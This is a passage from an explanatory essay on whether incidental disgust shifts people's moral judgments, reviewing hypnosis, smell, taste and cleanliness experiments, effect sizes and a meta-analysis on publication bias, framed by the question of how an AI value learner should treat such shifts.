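# Do disgust, disease and danger change people's moral judgments, and should a system that learns human values count the change?

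## What moral judgments are, how they are measured, and what counts as a shift

Moral psychology studies how people come to see acts as right or wrong, and a long-running dispute in the field is whether a person's surroundings can change those judgments. Suppose a woman reads about a man who finds a wallet and keeps the cash. On a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong), she rates his act a 5. A week later she reads the same story in a room that stinks of garbage. The smell has no bearing on what the man did, but she now rates his act a 6.

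The extra point could have several explanations. The stench may have made the theft feel worse. It may have annoyed her with whoever chose the room, and she judged the man with the wallet more harshly as a result. Or she may waver between 5 and 6 on questions like this regardless of the smell. Even if the smell did raise her rating, that wouldn't tell us whether the 6 reflects something she values or is a mistake.

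The same puzzle arises in building a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. A system that receives only a rating of 6 has no information about the smell in the room. If smells, epidemics or frightening news change people's ratings, the system's designers have to decide whether to treat the change as evidence about values or remove it as noise.

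Psychologists have run many experiments close to this case. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues had participants make moral judgments near a bad smell, in a disgusting room, after recalling a disgusting experience, or after watching a video. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, gathered about fifty such experiments and found that, unlike the case of the woman and the wallet, the overwhelming majority compared different people, some in a disgust condition and some not. Comparing different people is reasonable because a person who remembers giving a 5 may give another 5 just to be consistent. But it means that researchers in this literature have almost never observed one person's rating change, and instead infer the change from the gap between two group averages.

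### Moral intuitions and moral foundations

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of someone's action or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. He deliberately leaves the boundary of the definition vague. For example, most philosophers would not call a low-fat diet a moral virtue, but some health-conscious circles look down on people who eat cheeseburgers.

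A moral intuition is a quick sense that an act is right or wrong, formed without conscious reasoning. Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no regrets. Most people who hear it say at once that the siblings did wrong. They then look for reasons, such as the risk of an inbred child or harm to someone, but the details of the story rule these out. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

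Older theories in psychology, especially Lawrence Kohlberg's, treated conscious reasoning as the source of moral judgment. Haidt argued that an intuition usually comes first and causes the judgment, and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend it. If he is right, a bad feeling from another source, such as the room with the garbage, might also influence the judgment. Haidt added that he was describing how people judge, not how they should. He cited evidence that following intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous public policy.

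Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, describes what the intuitions are about. It starts from five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they are said to hold groups together. According to the theory, all five are available to people everywhere, and cultures build different moralities on them. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a son who eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Brahmins in India thought this immoral because it broke practices that deal with the pollution of death, while people in Western countries generally see nothing wrong with the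 haircut.

### Vignettes and questionnaires

The most direct way to measure a moral judgment is to describe an act in a few sentences, which psychologists call a vignette, and ask how wrong the act is. A vignette gives people something concrete to judge, but a single act usually has more than one possible moral meaning. One of Schnall and colleagues' vignettes described driving to work instead of walking, and when Landy and Goodwin tried to sort the vignettes by type, they gave up on classifying this one. Driving might be morally neutral, a wrong against the neighbors who breathe the fumes, or a violation of the purity of nature.

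The other common tool, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, covers moral concerns in general. Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote it, and the July 2008 version has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents say how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the agreement part, which some researchers call the judgment part, they accept or reject a statement. The table paraphrases one item from each part for every foundation.

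| Foundation | Relevance item: does it matter whether... | Agreement item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | someone suffered emotionally | Compassion for people who suffer is the highest virtue |
| Fairness | some people got different treatment from others | A society needs justice above all |
| Loyalty | someone betrayed his or her group | People should stand by relatives who have done wrong |
| Authority | someone showed disrespect for authority | Every child needs to learn respect for authority |
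| Purity | someone did something disgusting | Disgusting acts are wrong even when they harm nobody |

Respondents answer each item from 0 to 5. Every foundation has three relevance items and three agreement items, so its score runs from 0 to 30. Two more items are used to identify inattentive respondents, such as one on whether being good at math matters to right and wrong. Politically moderate Americans averaged 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals generally scored a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the binding foundations. Conservatives generally showed the opposite pattern.

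The two parts measure slightly different things. In the relevance answers, people report how they judge, and they may be wrong about that. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted them much better when it allowed for the two kinds of items. So if an event changes the relevance answers but not the agreement answers, it may have changed how people describe their morality more than what they condemn.

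The purity items pose a separate problem for research on disgust because two of the six mention disgusting acts outright. Someone who feels sick may have disgusting acts on her mind and rate those two items higher, which would raise her purity score even if her views on chastity or obedience to God had not changed.

In 2023 Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, which they built with data from 25 populations because the old one had performed poorly outside Western countries. They dropped the relevance format, which they said made the scales less consistent and confused some researchers. They also split fairness into equality, which covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers intuitions that people should be rewarded according to their merit or contribution. A person can care about both or neither, so in studies that used the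 old version, a steady fairness score could hide a rise in one concern and a fall in the other.

### Three things that might shift, and for how long

A headline that says disgust or danger "changes people's morals" could be referring to any of three changes. The smallest is a change in the verdict on one act, like the woman's move from 5 to 6. A broader one is a change in the weight a person gives to a whole foundation. If she came to care more about loyalty, her ratings of disloyal acts in general should rise, but her ratings of cruel acts need not. The third, which differs in kind, is a change in which acts she regards as moral matters at all. Inbar and Pizarro, in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, give the example of smoking, which can go from being seen as "unhealthy" to being seen as "immoral".

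One of these changes can occur without the others. A harsher verdict on one wallet thief is weak evidence that a person now gives more weight to fairness, because that change would have to affect their judgments of many acts. Vignettes are well suited to measuring verdicts, and the questionnaire to measuring weights. To find out whether the moral domain has grown, researchers need to ask about acts that people previously saw as neutral, but many studies include none.

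Passing states, stable traits and lasting changes of values also differ in duration. A passing state is how someone feels now, such as nausea that fades when she leaves the room. A stable trait is how she tends to be. Trait disgust sensitivity, for instance, is how easily a person is disgusted in general, and it varies a good deal between people. A lasting change of values persists after its cause has gone.

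Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) pooled 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between trait disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. Easily disgusted people therefore tend to judge more harshly, although the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in judgments. This doesn't show that a bad smell would make any of them harsher. The influence might even run the other way. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter disgusting things because somebody else broke a rule, such as cleaning up after a dog. People who judge harshly may notice such lapses more, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also increase both disgust sensitivity and severity.

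A single session in a smelly room cannot show whether a change in someone's judgment is temporary or lasting. To find out, researchers have to ask again once the smell is gone. If the woman goes back to her 5, the room affected her answer for an afternoon. If she is still giving 6s a year later, something more like her values may have changed, though many other things during that year could also have caused the change.

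### Where the disgust comes from and what it might do

Incidental disgust comes from something unrelated to the act being judged, like the garbage in the wallet case. Integral disgust comes from the act itself. If the story had been about a family that ate its dead dog, the reader might have felt disgust even in a clean room.

Psychologists testing whether feelings cause judgments prefer to use incidental feelings. With integral disgust, they can't easily tell whether the reader condemns the family because she feels sick, feels sick because she condemns them, or does both because of a thought about what happened to the dog. Using a smell in the room to cause the disgust removes much of that ambiguity. Disgust also suits these experiments better than anger, as Landy and Goodwin explain, because anger usually responds to some offense and so brings a moral judgment with it, while rot and excrement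 can disgust people when no one has done anything wrong.

The usual explanation of how incidental disgust could affect a verdict is that people sometimes mistake a feeling they already have for a reaction to what they are judging. Psychologists call this the affect-as-information account. *Scents of right and wrong*, a study of odors in adults and preschoolers, draws on it. This misattribution should happen most when people have not noticed where the feeling came from.

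Landy and Goodwin distinguish three hypotheses about disgust and moral judgment that people often confuse. Keeping track of the direction of causation helps to tell them apart.

The elicitation hypothesis holds that judging an act wrong produces disgust. Inbar and Pizarro describe an experiment in which a computer program, posing as a person, offered participants $1 out of $10 and kept $9. Participants reported disgust at such offers and showed it in their faces, and the more disgust they felt, the more likely they were to refuse the money. Critics reply that a disgusted face may be a deliberate signal of disapproval, and that English speakers often say "disgusted" when they mean angry. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives no reason to expect the garbage to change the woman's rating, because the disgust would come after the judgment.

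According to the amplification hypothesis, incidental disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. In the wallet case, keeping the cash was already rated 5 for wrongness, and the smell raises the rating to 6. Schnall and colleagues reported such results, but later researchers have disputed them.

The moralization hypothesis goes further and holds that disgust alone makes people condemn morally neutral acts. Researchers could test this in a laboratory by checking whether people in the foul room find fault with an act that people in the clean room consider innocent. The everyday example is smoking. Inbar and Pizarro have in mind an act that disgust reliably accompanies, presumably over many encounters, whereas an experiment disgusts people once and then gives them a questionnaire. Repeated disgust could have led many people to see smoking as immoral even if a single episode has no such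 effect.

### How large is a shift?

Studies use different scales, so researchers need a common unit for differences. The usual one is the effect size d, which Poldrack (2020), in *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century*, defines as the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the mean of the treated group (the people in the foul room), M₂ is the mean of the control group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread within the groups. If s is 1.5 points and the foul room raises the average rating by 0.75 points, d is 0.5. In Poldrack's table, values below 0.2 are negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and 0.8 or above large.

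Those labels are not very informative, and there is a more intuitive way to read d. Pick one treated person and one control at random. How often does the treated person give the higher rating? Assume that ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the two people's ratings is then also normal. Its mean is the difference between the group means, which equals dσ, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The treated person scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

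P = Φ(dσ / σ√2) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With no effect at all, P is 50%. At d = 0.2 it is 56%, at d = 0.5 it is 64%, and at d = 0.8 it is 71%. For comparison, *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, a teaching note on a 1992 proposal by the psychologists McGraw and Wong, works out the figure for height: a random young American man is taller than a random young American woman 92% of the time. That corresponds to a d of about 2. On the elicitation hypothesis, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, pooled 78 results and arrived at 0.55 (on a close relative of d that corrects for small samples), or about 65%.

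Ratings on a seven-point scale often tie, so these percentages are approximate. They also compare pairs of different people, so a d of 0.5 does not mean that the smell affected 64% of participants. The same average shift could occur if everyone's ratings rose by half a standard deviation, or if a minority's ratings rose much more and the rest stayed the same.

Effect sizes in journals also tend to be too large because of publication bias, the tendency for studies that found an effect to be published more often than those that did not. The bias inflates effects most when samples are small. In an experiment with 20 people in each room, the observed d varies widely by chance and reaches conventional statistical significance only at about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.2, every study of this size that finds a significant effect will report a figure at least three times too high, and if journals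 publish mainly those studies, readers will see mostly large effects. With 500 people in each room, the threshold falls to about 0.12, so a study can detect the true effect without exaggerating it much.

Averaging the published studies does not fix this, because the average leaves out the missing studies too. A direct replication is a new study that repeats an earlier one's procedure as closely as possible. It helps most when it has many more participants and the researchers commit to publishing whatever they find. One failed replication does not refute the original, because the new team may have used a weaker smell or a different group of students, but it is much harder to explain away several large replications that fail in different laboratories.

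## The view that disgust drives moral judgment

The psychologists who first reported that incidental disgust makes people judge more harshly were testing a theory of where moral judgments come from, which Haidt called the social intuitionist model. In this model, intuition comes before reasoning. One person's arguments may change another's mind, but mostly by triggering a new intuition, and people also pick up judgments just by learning what their friends think. Haidt allowed that someone can reason her way to a verdict alone, or drop an intuition after looking at the case from the other side, but he thought people seldom did either.

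Many of these intuitions come with a feeling. In a passage that Landy and Goodwin quote, Haidt says people condemn incest because "one feels a quick flash of revulsion at the thought of incest" and one knows that something is wrong.

Haidt already had reasons to focus on disgust. In 1993 he and two colleagues found that people regard some disgusting but harmless acts, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it, as moral wrongs rather than breaches of custom. In *Body psyche and culture*, Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997) then compared Israeli, Japanese, Greek and Hopi notions of disgust and noted that in many cultures disgust had expanded from food to the social order. But the disgust in both cases is integral, meaning that it is a response to the thing being judged, so neither observation shows that disgust causes the condemnation.

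Incidental disgust avoids this problem. If the smell of garbage changes someone's verdict on the wallet thief, the cause seems to be a feeling with no moral content. A follower of Kohlberg can't reply that a belief about wrongdoing made the person harsh, as he could if the feeling were anger.

### Disgust at a single word

The earliest published experiment of this kind used hypnosis to induce disgust. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized 64 people who respond strongly to hypnosis and told them that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a certain word, which was *take* for half the groups and *often* for the other half. They also told everyone to forget the instruction.

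Participants then rated how wrong six acts were by marking a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100. Each story came in two versions with the same meaning. In one story, a congressman who gives speeches against corruption either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. Everyone read three stories with *take* and three with *often*, so each person's trigger word appeared in half of the stories.

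Wheatley and Haidt analyzed the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On average, they rated stories with their trigger word 73.9 and stories without it 64.7. The gap ranged from 24 points for a story about sex between second cousins to zero for one about a man who eats his dead dog. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants later asked "Would you like to take a cookie?", people with the trigger word *take* took 0.5 cookies on average, while the others took 1.2.

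In a second experiment, the researchers analyzed data from 63 of 94 new participants and found a smaller gap, 73.4 against 69.6. The difference wasn't statistically significant in an ordinary t-test (p = .09), but it was in a rank-based test they added because of outliers. They also asked about something incidental to each story, such as shopping malls after the shoplifting story, to see whether the trigger word made people negative about everything. Those answers didn't change significantly, but participants answered the shopping mall question last, and a brief pang of disgust may have faded by then.

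The second experiment is best known for a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions and "tries to take" (or "often picks") topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated his conduct 2.7 for wrongness without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. Wheatley and Haidt had predicted that people would see nothing to condemn and override the feeling. Instead, some participants found reasons to suspect him. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something," and another thought Dan was a "popularity-seeking snob".

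This looks a lot like Haidt's description of people who hear about the brother and sister and reach a verdict before they search for reasons. It is also early evidence for the moralization hypothesis. Still, 14 on a scale of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong", and the finding rests on one story.

With hypnosis, a word triggers the disgust, so participants can't resent the experimenter for it, as they might with later methods. The main drawback is that the results describe only very hypnotizable people, and the researchers excluded about a third of them. David and Olatunji (2011) used conditioning instead of hypnosis to link disgust to the word *part* and found no effect on moral judgment.

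### Smells, films and bitter drinks

The four experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* used more ordinary sources of disgust. In one, participants filled out a questionnaire beside a trash bucket that researchers had left clean or sprayed lightly or heavily with a novelty "fart spray". People near a sprayed bucket judged the acts more harshly than people near the clean one. In the other three experiments, participants worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.

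In those three experiments, only people high in private body consciousness, the tendency to attend to sensations inside one's body, judged more harshly than controls. This fits the view, since a feeling can hardly influence someone who doesn't notice it, but it makes the claim narrower. Landy and Goodwin point out that the check on whether the dirty desk had disgusted people was unsuccessful, which makes that result weaker evidence than the others.

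In the film experiment, Schnall, Haidt and their colleagues also made one group of participants sad, to test whether any bad mood, not just disgust, makes people judge more harshly. The sad participants did not judge more harshly. Across the four experiments, disgust also affected judgments of acts that were not disgusting.

In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, a philosopher who holds that moral judgments consist partly of emotions, tested whether taste affects moral judgment. They gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water and asked them to rate moral transgressions. Those who had the bitter drink condemned the acts most. Bitterness was a natural choice because, on one theory, disgust grew out of the reflex that makes infants and rats expel bitter food. However, with only about 19 people per drink, the experiment could only report a large effect or none.

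### Clean hands and milder verdicts

If feeling dirty makes people harsher, feeling clean might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey tested this in two experiments, reported in *With a Clean Conscience* (2008). In one experiment, 40 students made sentences out of scrambled words. For half of them, many of the word sets included words such as *pure*, *washed* and *immaculate*. All the students then rated six acts, including keeping the money from a found wallet, from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong).

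Students who had seen the cleanliness words gave an average rating of 4.98, and the rest gave 5.81. The difference is a d of about 0.6, but with 20 people in each group it falls just short of conventional significance (p is about .06). The two groups' reported moods did not differ, so if the words made students more lenient, they did it without any measurable change in disgust or any other emotion. Schnall, Benton and Harvey accept this, and read Haidt's model as a claim about quick, automatic processes, some of which need not be emotional.

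In the other experiment, all 43 students in the analysis watched the *Trainspotting* scene and then moved to a second room to judge the same acts. The experimenter told half of them that the second room was a staff room that had to stay clean and had them wash their hands. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students who washed rated keeping the money 4.6, and those who didn't wash rated it 5.7. Across all six acts, the effect size (d) was about 0.85.

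Washing may have reduced the harshness by removing the disgust, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers did not measure disgust after the washing because they feared drawing attention to it, and the talk of a clean and tidy room may have had its own effect. They also had no group that washed without having seen the film, so the experiment can't separate the removal of disgust from a general effect of washing.

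Other researchers have studied how wrongdoing affects the desire to be clean. *The Bitter Truth about Morality*, a follow-up on taste, describes an experiment in which people who had lied by voicemail preferred mouthwash to other products, while people who had lied by email preferred hand sanitizer. Results on whether cleanliness makes people more lenient have been less consistent. Tobia, Chapman and Stich exposed students and philosophers to the smell of Lysol as a cleanliness cue. According to Salvo and colleagues, the smell raised philosophers' ratings of acts they imagined doing themselves and lowered their ratings of other people's acts, while students' ratings rose for both. Across 21 studies that used washing or reminders of cleanliness and dirt, Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of zero.

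### Does disgust affect only purity?

Supporters of the view disagree about which moral judgments disgust affects. Wheatley and Haidt found an effect on judgments of a bribe, and Schnall, Haidt and their colleagues found one for many kinds of acts. Moral foundations theory links disgust to purity in particular, which suggests a narrower effect. Two studies that Landy and Goodwin describe fit the narrower version. Horberg and colleagues (2009) used the *Trainspotting* clip again and found that it made people judge violations of purity more harshly, but not acts that directly harmed someone.

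Seidel and Prinz (2013) compared disgust with anger. People who heard someone vomiting while they made their judgments were harsher only about purity violations. People who heard an irritating noise, which made them angry, were harsher about harm and unfairness but not about purity. A general bad mood does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have affected all three kinds of judgment whichever sound caused it. If purity judgments were simply easier to shift, the irritating noise should have shifted them too.

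In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), participants kept a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they made moral judgments. In one experiment, the fake vomit group recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, and the ice water group did the reverse. But in another experiment, on offenses in general, the ice water group gave the most severe judgments. Plain discomfort can therefore make judgments harsher at least as much as disgust can. Cheng, Ottati and Price (2013) likewise found that several arousing emotions besides disgust made people harsher.

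A recent study found evidence against the link between disgust and judgments of purity. In *Scents of right and wrong*, 36 Chinese undergraduates judged the same six acts on three occasions, two weeks apart, while they smelled fish, strawberry or plain water. They condemned acts of cruelty more when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberry (d = 0.41), but their judgments of purity violations did not differ significantly between the odors. The fishy smell also made no significant difference compared with water, so the difference on cruelty may have arisen more because strawberry made people lenient than because disgust made them harsh. A study with 36 people and three acts of each kind gives weak grounds for rejecting the link. But it is one of the few in which the same people judged the same acts more than once, and it gives little support to the view that disgust drives moral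 judgment.

### Feeling as information, or feeling as disapproval

Supporters have proposed two accounts of how disgust affects moral judgment, and they make different predictions. In the first, the misattribution account, someone who smells garbage takes part of her queasiness as evidence about the man and the wallet.

A small model makes the consequences easier to follow. Let A be the disgust that the act itself causes, S the disgust that the smell causes, and w the share of S that she mistakes for a reaction to the act. Her rating is then

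R = c + k(A + wS)

where c stands for everything else she takes into account and k for how much weight she gives to feelings. In a clean room S is zero and she gives c + kA, so the smell adds kwS to her rating.

If she realizes that the smell is making her feel sick, w falls to zero and the effect should vanish, even though she feels as sick as before. A stronger source of disgust may therefore also have less effect, because people notice it. For example, if S doubles from 2 to 4 while w falls from 0.5 to 0.1, wS drops from 1 to 0.4.

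Schnall, Haidt and their colleagues gave an explanation of this sort for a pilot study in which participants put an arm into a gooey, disgusting substance and judged no more harshly than anyone else. They suggested that the goo was so obvious that people blamed all their disgust on it. This is possible, but it shows how easily the account can explain away null results. If a faint smell has no effect, the disgust was too weak (S was too small), and if a revolting smell has no effect, too little of the disgust affected the judgment (w was too small). Researchers can test the account properly only if they measure or control whether participants know where their disgust comes from. For example, they could expose everyone to the same faint smell and tell a random half about it before they judge.

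Prinz gives disgust a more basic role. He argued in 2006 that emotions are part of moral disapproval itself. On this account, when disgust from the garbage merges with a person's reaction to the theft, she disapproves more, even if she draws no conclusion from the feeling. Learning the source of the disgust should then reduce its effect only if it makes the disgust fade or makes her stop feeling it toward the theft.

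One participant in the hypnosis experiments who remembered the instruction told Wheatley and Haidt that the word "still disgusted me anyway and affected my ratings". This is some evidence against misattribution, since the participant knew the source of the disgust. But it is only one remark, and Wheatley and Haidt left such participants out of their analysis, so their results don't show whether remembering usually removed the effect.

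Prinz's account can also explain the results with the two sounds. If disapproval of impurity consists partly of disgust and disapproval of cruelty partly of anger, each emotion should strengthen its own kind of disapproval. The misattribution account can explain the results in a similar way, but only with the extra assumption that people treat disgust as evidence of impurity and anger as evidence of harm or unfairness.

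Disgust is usually directed at something, so Prinz needs to explain how disgust at a trash bucket becomes disapproval of a thief. Disgust already aimed at the wrongdoer should raise fewer problems. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, had 275 people read about John, who snacks on either chips or dead skin from his feet, and then either shoplifts or masturbates in a public restroom. Readers thought the skin-eating John had a worse character (d = 0.51), but they did not judge the shoplifting or masturbation significantly more harshly, or want to punish him more. Even disgust directed at a person, then, may change what people think of him without changing their judgment of the act.

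Another objection comes from cases in which people's feelings don't match their verdicts. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) gave people dilemmas in which someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm. If moral judgments consist of emotions, or follow the strongest one, people who felt more disgust than sympathy should have rejected the incest. But people's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers better than the balance of disgust and sympathy did. Haidt could count a quick sense of harm as an intuition too, but this result is harder to reconcile with the claim that disgust in particular drives the verdict, at least when people have a harm to weigh against their disgust.

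### Who should show the effect, and when

After some researchers failed to find the effect, others suggested that it occurs only in certain people or circumstances. Psychologists call a factor that changes the size of an effect a moderator. Many of the proposed moderators concern how people handle their feelings. Landy and Goodwin list experiments in which disgust made people's moral judgments harsher only if they had poor control over their attention, were bad at telling their emotions apart or, in a Japanese study, scored low on mindfulness.

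People high in private body consciousness showed the effect, but mindful people did not, even though both groups attend to what they feel. The misattribution account can explain both results if noticing a sensation is different from knowing its cause. A person who notices her queasy stomach has more of a feeling to misattribute. If she also works out that the smell caused it, she has less reason to attribute it to what the thief did. This explanation is sensible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it still needs an experiment that measures both abilities in the same people.

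Another moderator, psychological distance, concerns the act rather than the judge. In *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2017) reasoned that people rely on feelings when they have little other information, and that our ancestors were more likely to catch infections from strangers than from family. They therefore expected disgust to matter more when a wrong seems remote. In one experiment, 234 people either described something disgusting that had happened to them or looked at a picture of a landscape. They then imagined each moral violation happening either right in front of them or far away in time or place.

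The disgusted group judged distant purity violations somewhat more harshly (d = 0.26, p = .05), but there was no reliable difference for near ones. Distance did not significantly change the effect of disgust on judgments of other violations. If the finding holds up, it could explain some of the failures, since researchers rarely control how close a story feels. But van Dijke and colleagues dropped 29 people from the disgust group because they had not described anything physically disgusting. Only that group had this task, so people who failed to follow instructions were removed from one group but not the other, and the two may no longer have been comparable.

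The effect may also depend on whom the disgust is aimed at. When Salvo and colleagues sorted studies by this, they found a sizable average effect where both the disgust and the judgment concerned other people (0.68, from 12 studies) and essentially none where the disgust had no target (−0.03, from 8 studies). The difference became marginal once they removed outliers. If the difference is real, it counts against the view, because a clean test of the view uses disgust without a target, such as disgust caused by a smell in the air.

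Searching for moderators also produces false positives. If disgust has no effect on anyone and a team tests five unrelated moderators at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A moderator deserves more trust when researchers name it in advance and other teams then replicate it. Private body consciousness was found to moderate the effect in three experiments, which is stronger evidence than most of the other moderators have, but all three experiments came from one team and one paper.

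### What supporters would need to find

*Emotions and Morality*, a page from Schnall's laboratory at the University of Cambridge, says that other researchers "replicated and extended" the 2008 findings. Many published supporting results, but most of their experiments had the same weaknesses as the originals. To establish the view, supporters need to find an effect in large samples, with the hypotheses and analysis registered before data collection. Registration would stop researchers from choosing a moderator or a statistical test after seeing the ratings.

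"Large" here means far more people than the founding experiments had. An experiment needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.2. If only half the population responds, for instance the half that attends to bodily sensations, the average effect falls to 0.1 and the experiment needs nearly 1,600 people per group. Researchers could keep the number at about 390 by measuring private body consciousness first and inviting only people with high scores.

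The source of disgust also must not offend participants. Someone at a filthy desk may think the experimenters are careless or rude, and someone annoyed at being treated badly has a moral reason to be in a harsh mood. This is the problem with anger that disgust was meant to avoid. A bitter drink that participants have agreed to taste is safer, and so is a word that hypnosis has made unpleasant. Another group should go through something equally unpleasant but not disgusting, as in the ice water experiments. Without that group, even a large and reliable effect might show only that discomfort makes people judge more harshly.

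## The view that passing disgust barely moves moral judgment

Landy and Goodwin doubt that incidental disgust has much effect on moral judgment, as do the psychologist Edward Royzman and the philosopher Joshua May. They think people judge an act mainly by what harm it did, what the person intended and which norms it broke. Someone reading about the wallet thinks about the owner's loss and the man's failure to return the money when he could have, and a bad smell is irrelevant to both.

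Some support comes from studies that compare the two explanations directly. Landy and Goodwin describe one in which Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) asked people about a guest who spits into a napkin at a dinner party. People's ratings of how immoral this was correlated more strongly with whether they thought it had negatively affected someone than with how disgusting they found it. Because this is a correlation, Haidt could reply that people condemned the guest first and then looked for a victim.

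Supporters of this view accept that wrongdoing can disgust people, and don't claim that emotions are irrelevant to morality. Even Kohlberg gave feelings some role, and Landy and Goodwin are not sure that anyone denies them one. People mostly disagree about how much feelings matter, so it helps to know how large an effect incidental disgust has.

### Averaging fifty experiments

Landy and Goodwin searched four databases, wrote to the researchers behind the published studies and asked for unpublished results on several mailing lists. They kept experiments that induced incidental disgust and then measured a moral judgment or something close to one, such as punishing another player in an economic game. They found 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants in total. One study covered only morally neutral acts, which left 50 that tested the amplification hypothesis, 31 published and 19 unpublished.

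They converted each result to a standardized effect size, d, which was positive if the disgusted group judged more harshly, and gave more weight to the more precise studies. The average d was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. The true effect also seems to differ between studies. By a standard formula, about two-thirds of the variation in results is beyond what chance would produce. This isn't surprising, because the studies induced disgust in very different ways, including hypnosis and fart spray.

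An effect of 0.11 is very small. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, it comes to about a sixth of a point. The woman who went from 5 to 6 moved six times as far. With the formula for comparing two random people,

P = Φ(0.11/√2) = Φ(0.078) ≈ 0.53

so a randomly chosen disgusted person judges more harshly than a randomly chosen control 53% of the time, against 50% if disgust did nothing. Landy and Goodwin put it another way: incidental disgust explains about 0.3% of the variance in people's moral judgments.

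This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim, made by Schnall, Haidt and their colleagues in 2008, that quick emotional reactions largely determine moral judgments, but it doesn't refute that claim. Anger at the thief could still determine someone's judgment even if the smell of garbage has no effect. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their analysis can't show that beliefs about harm determine moral judgments instead, because they didn't measure the effect of those beliefs.

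### Are studies missing?

The published studies found an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two averages fell just short of significance (p = .09). One explanation is that journals preferred positive results. Another is that the unpublished experiments were worse, but most of them checked whether their method disgusted people, and most passed.

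Supporters of the disgust view could also point out that the people who collected much of the unpublished evidence had a view of their own, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Three unpublished experiments by Baron, Royzman and Goodwin himself supplied 995 of the roughly 2,300 people in the unpublished group, and found effects of −0.15, −0.18 and 0.03.

Landy and Goodwin then looked for signs of publication bias within the published studies. They used a funnel plot, a graph with each study's effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical one. Large studies appear near the top, close to the average, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies that found little or no effect go unpublished, the plot will have fewer points at the bottom left than at the bottom right.

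Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line to the studies' results. An intercept of zero means that small and large studies report the same effects on average. The intercept here was 1.15 (p = .003), so the small published studies reported larger effects than the large ones.

To estimate what the average would be without the bias, they used a method called trim-and-fill. It works in four steps:

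1. Estimate how many studies on the right of the funnel have no counterpart on the left, and remove the most extreme ones.
2. Recalculate the average from the remaining studies, and repeat until the two sides match.
3. Put the removed studies back, and give each one an invented mirror image on the other side of the new center. If the center is at 0, a study that found 0.5 gets a twin at −0.5.
4. Average the real and the invented studies together.

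The method added ten invented studies to the 31 published ones, which lowered the average effect from 0.17 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

This number is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Trim-and-fill assumes that a lopsided funnel plot means studies are missing, but small experiments might have larger effects because their methods work better. A team that sprays a bad smell in a room can test fewer people than a team that shows pictures online, but the spray may be more effective. In that case, trim-and-fill would remove a real effect.

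It can also correct too little. It assumes that the lowest results are missing, whereas journals tend to select for statistical significance. Critics had already pointed out that it often leaves the average too high, and Landy and Goodwin responded by choosing a version that usually adds more studies.

So the −0.01 is weak evidence that the effect is exactly zero. I would put more weight on the 0.03, because it is an average of results that people actually collected.

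The average also depends on what counts as a moral judgment. Three of the studies measured punishment in economic games, and two of those had the largest effects in the set (1.34 and 1.44), with only 45 and 30 participants. When Landy and Goodwin left out all three, the average fell to 0.08.

### Taste, smell and neutral acts

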